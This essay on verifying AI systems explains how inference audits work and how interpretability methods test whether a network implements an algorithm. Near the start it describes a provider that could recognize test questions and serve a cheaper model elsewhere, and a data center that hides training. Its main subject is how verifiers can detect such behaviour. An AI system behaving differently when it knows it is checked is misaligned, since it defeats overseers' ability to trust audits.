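*IMMACULATE* (2026) combines random checks with cryptographic proofs. Rounding makes it infeasible to prove that the provider ran the model exactly as specified, so the provider has to prove how far its scores were from those of the claimed model. Only the requests selected for an audit need a proof, which limits the extra computation, and the scheme doesn't rely on the protected hardware used for attestation.

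#### What else the machines did

A verifier also has to keep the provider from knowing which requests will be checked. If a provider can recognize test questions, it can answer those with the right model and everything else with a cheaper one, much as the chip gives wrong answers only after a secret sequence. The verifier can avoid this by checking a random sample of ordinary requests after the provider has answered them.

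Even if every answer passes, the data center may also be doing other work, such as secretly training a new model. Suppose the center has 1,000 AI chips and the verified answers account for the work of 600. The other 400 could be idle or training, and the proofs don't show which. To rule out secret training, a regulator would have to establish that the center has only 1,000 chips and then account for the remaining 400.

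## Neural networks: machines whose algorithm no compiler wrote

A customer who knows which model a data center runs may still not know how the model arrives at its answers. A neural network is a long calculation that uses fixed numbers, called parameters or weights. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, called activations, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with 0. A neuron is a unit that produces one activation.

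We can make two claims about a chip that runs such a network. The first is that the chip carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. People wrote the program for that arithmetic and a compiler translated it, so the methods for ordinary programs apply, with some allowance for rounding. The second is that the weights make the arithmetic follow an algorithm a person could understand, such as "find the subject of the sentence, then choose a verb that agrees with it". Nobody wrote that algorithm. Training started from random weights and gradually changed them to reduce the network's errors, so a verifier has no source text or compiler to consult.

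Proving the first claim hardly helps prove the second, because the same arithmetic program can run any network of the same design, including one with random weights, just as a processor can run any machine code.

### Weights as machine code

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares studying a network's inner workings to reverse engineering a compiled program.

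| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Machine code | Parameters |
| Processor | Network architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | A neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons |

A neural network, like an operating system, has far too many possible inputs to test them all. People can still understand an operating system from its code, because the code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, which is a reason to study its internals. In both cases, the reader first has to find the variables. The statement y = x + 5 tells us little until we know what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer who has only a block of memory must work out where one variable ends and the next begins.

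A network's state is harder to divide into meaningful parts than an ordinary computer's. Processors work on whole bytes, so programmers and compilers tend to keep one thing in each byte. Rules such as "replace negative results with 0" act on each neuron separately, which similarly makes each neuron more likely to represent one thing, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. Olah thinks that dividing the activations into parts we can understand separately is essential, but admits that such a part is surprisingly hard to define.

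The comparison with decompiling also fails because we can't check an algorithm recovered from a network by rebuilding the network. Someone who decompiles a game can compile the recovered source and compare the bytes, but training a second network on the same task from different random weights would give different weights. A network may also have no short description to recover, whereas a compiled program began as source code.

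Researchers have much better access to a network than to most chips, since they can read and change any activation at any step. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated processor but learned little from methods that began without a hypothesis. The approach that has received the most theoretical attention therefore begins with a proposed algorithm.

### Swapping values between two runs

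In one task from animal psychology, a subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. A natural algorithm sets B1 to 1 if the first two objects are the same, sets B2 to 1 if the last two are the same, and answers "yes" if B1 equals B2.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network for this task. A simplified version has four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and calculates

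```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)      h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)      h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

y = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) + max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
```

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0. The proposed state map sets B1 to 1 if h1 equals h2, and B2 to 1 if h3 equals h4.

For an ordinary program, we checked that a square commutes when the machine and the program run undisturbed. Causal abstraction also requires it to commute after somebody interferes. If i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm and τ is the state map, then

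τ(result of the network after i) = result of the algorithm after ω(i).

An interchange intervention is a convenient change of this kind. We run the network on a base input and on a source input. Then we run it on the base input again, but replace h1 and h2 with their values from the source run. We make the same kind of replacement for B1 in the algorithm and compare the answers.

| Run | h1, h2, h3, h4 | y | B1, B2 | Answer |
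|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | no |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | no |
| Base with h1, h2 and B1 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts that combining parts of two "no" runs will give a "yes", and the network does output "yes". With 16 possible base inputs and 16 sources, there are 256 swaps for B1, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps that match, which is 100 percent here. If we wrongly claimed that h1 alone holds B1, only 168 of the 256 swaps would match, or about 66 percent, even though the network answers every ordinary input correctly.

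#### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Suppose p is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. A network might keep p + q in one neuron and p − q in another, so that neither neuron holds p. To swap p, we recover p as half the sum of the two activations and q as half their difference, replace p, and convert back. If the base has p = 0 and q = 1, its neurons hold 1 and −1. Replacing p with 1 changes them to 2 and 0.

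Apart from a change of scale, this conversion is a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a network trained on the two-pairs task. No grouping of its neurons matched B1 and B2, but a rotation of a layer's activations revealed both. Researchers find such rotations with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* applied this approach to the language model Alpaca, and later work has used it on a model with 8 billion parameters.

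The method trains the map to pass the test, so we need to know how easily a map can pass when the network doesn't use the algorithm.

### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

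- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input leaves its own pattern of activations, a map can in principle contain a table that matches each pattern to its input and to the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then does the computing, as in the arguments that a rock can add. The small network above breaks the second assumption, because the input pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give h1 = h2 = 0, so no map can recover x1 from those activations.

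The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps. They used single neurons, rotations and similar linear maps, and non-linear maps that were themselves neural networks. On a small network trained on the two-pairs task, the accuracy of linear maps for B1 and B2 fell substantially in the third layer, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

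The second task used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave the bag to", the model has to continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps reached 100 percent on models of every size before training, when the models' weights were still random.

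Even with non-linear maps, accuracy stayed near 50 percent for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, probably because the maps were too small. More importantly, a map for the sentence task did badly on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Tests on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed this.

#### Replies

Geiger and colleagues largely accept the theorem, which they compare to Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments. They think the map is enough for a minimal notion of implementation, because anyone who has it can control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains what a network does. Usually we want to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm with B1 and B2, we expect the child to succeed with pairs of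 arrows too. A map that works only for the inputs used to find it gives us no basis for predicting what the network will do with others.

They also cite evidence that more natural maps do help with prediction. Jing Huang and colleagues found variables using linear maps, then used those variables to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

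This reply seems right for a verifier, who usually wants to rely on a network in new situations. So the claim has to specify the kind of map before the search begins, and the test inputs should differ from the training inputs in ways that matter.

Most researchers allow only linear maps. Each layer begins by multiplying and adding its inputs, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract. But networks can also store information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activations and its position in the pattern's size. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody had yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

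### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the problem. Its example is a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron, g, that holds −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman. Nothing in the model uses g. Another quantity, s, controls the verb, which is plural when s is above 0.

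Suppose s is −0.5 in two sentences, one about a man (g = −1) and one about a woman (g = 1), so both get a singular verb. Someone proposes that g + s is a single variable and replaces the man's value, −1.5, with the woman's, 0.5, while leaving g − s at −0.5. The man's sentence then has g = 0 and s = 0.5, so its verb becomes plural. This looks like evidence that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the verb changed because the proposed map combined two unrelated quantities into one variable.

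Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map in Pythia-1b, a real model with about a billion parameters. They then examined a more believable claim about Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If the model has a variable for the carry, swapping in its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this variable. A rotation followed by a linear transformation of two dimensions made the swaps work.

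Again, one of those two dimensions separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other shifted the answer. The same technique could make a "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. When the researchers removed both dimensions from the model's activations, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence that the model hardly uses the supposed variable.

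A verifier should therefore check both whether swaps have the predicted effect and whether the network still does the task without the proposed variable. Swaps can also put a network into states that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes a method of training the maps that limits this.

### Many explanations of one small network

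The problems so far have come from complicated or badly chosen maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a different problem in networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

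The first was to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections, and it is perfect if it computes XOR on its own. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A network with a spare neuron shows how this happens. Suppose a neuron holds a + b, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as 1, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5 as 1. A later neuron computes XOR from a OR b and a AND b. If a second neuron also holds a + b, and a third clearly holds a AND b, we can read the first two as OR and OR, OR and AND, or AND and OR. In all three readings, the three gates' outputs determine a XOR b.

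The second, stricter test was to start with an algorithm and look for it with swaps. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 and tried two of them on this network. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match by the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once (up to four) reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left fewer spare neurons.

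Some of these explanations may differ only by a neuron that does nothing useful, so the totals probably overstate the disagreement. But that doesn't explain how two different algorithms could pass every swap. The problem also occurs outside XOR. In a network of roughly 117,000 parameters that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

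#### Does it matter?

Machine code also fits many source programs, and we accepted any source with the right behavior. Similarly, someone who wants only to predict or control a network's outputs may not need to choose between two explanations that do this equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

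That answer doesn't help a verifier who wants to know whether a network computes its result in one particular way. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle the question in these experiments, and needing one more neuron isn't obviously a reason to reject an explanation. Stricter tests might exclude more candidates, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match under intervention does not by itself locate each variable in the network.

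In larger networks, nobody can list all the candidates, so the answer may depend on the search method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different choices an analyst could reasonably defend produce circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. A verifier who reports a single circuit should at least repeat the search with other data and settings.

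### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can test these methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The program is written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. Unlike a trained network, the resulting network has a source program and a compiler, so researchers can check whether an interpretability tool recovers the right variables in the right places.

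A tool that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable on others. Success is weaker evidence that it will work on trained networks, because a compiler may arrange weights much more neatly than training does. Tracr's developers also suggest replacing part of a trained network with a compiled part and checking whether the whole still works. They don't expect anyone to compile a full language model this way. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the reverse problem of recovering a program from compiled weights.

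*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for recovering programs from trained neural networks. MIPS turned networks into Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. As with a decompiler's output, a verifier still has to check such a program against the network, and even a program that agrees with the network on every input may reach its answers by different steps.

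The tasks had short solutions, so the result doesn't show whether a large language model contains a readable program. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) searches for programs that describe attention rather than a whole network. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in its input.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof about the weights avoids some of the uncertainty about explanations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers, and aimed to prove that a particular network gets at least a certain share of inputs right.

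The obvious way to prove that a network outputs the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs, and each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose the network seems to give most of its attention to the largest number and then copy that number to the output. In the simplest case, we could calculate how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and how strongly the network favors each of the 64 numbers when copying it. From these 2,080 results, we could derive a guarantee that covers all 16.8 million lists.

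*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and calculates a worst-case bound on the network's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, but it may then be too weak to be useful, for example that the network gets at least 0 percent right. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and they used the tightness of the bound to judge how faithful an explanation was.

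The main obstacle was the part of the weights that an explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 small leftover terms could each change that lead by up to 0.01. If the terms are random and independent, they typically change it by at most about 0.1 in total, so the network is almost always right. But a proof has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead at once, which would lower it by 1 and reverse the answer. Such errors add up from step to step. Gross and colleagues suggest that future methods might use arguments about typical cases instead of the worst case, but a verifier would then no longer have a proof that holds for all possible values of the leftover terms.

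Their transformers had one layer and lacked some of the usual components of a language model, yet even for these, one part of the proof was hard to shorten. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later groups that have used the method. Larger models present a further difficulty, because nobody has written a specification as exact as "the largest of K numbers" for most of what a language model does.
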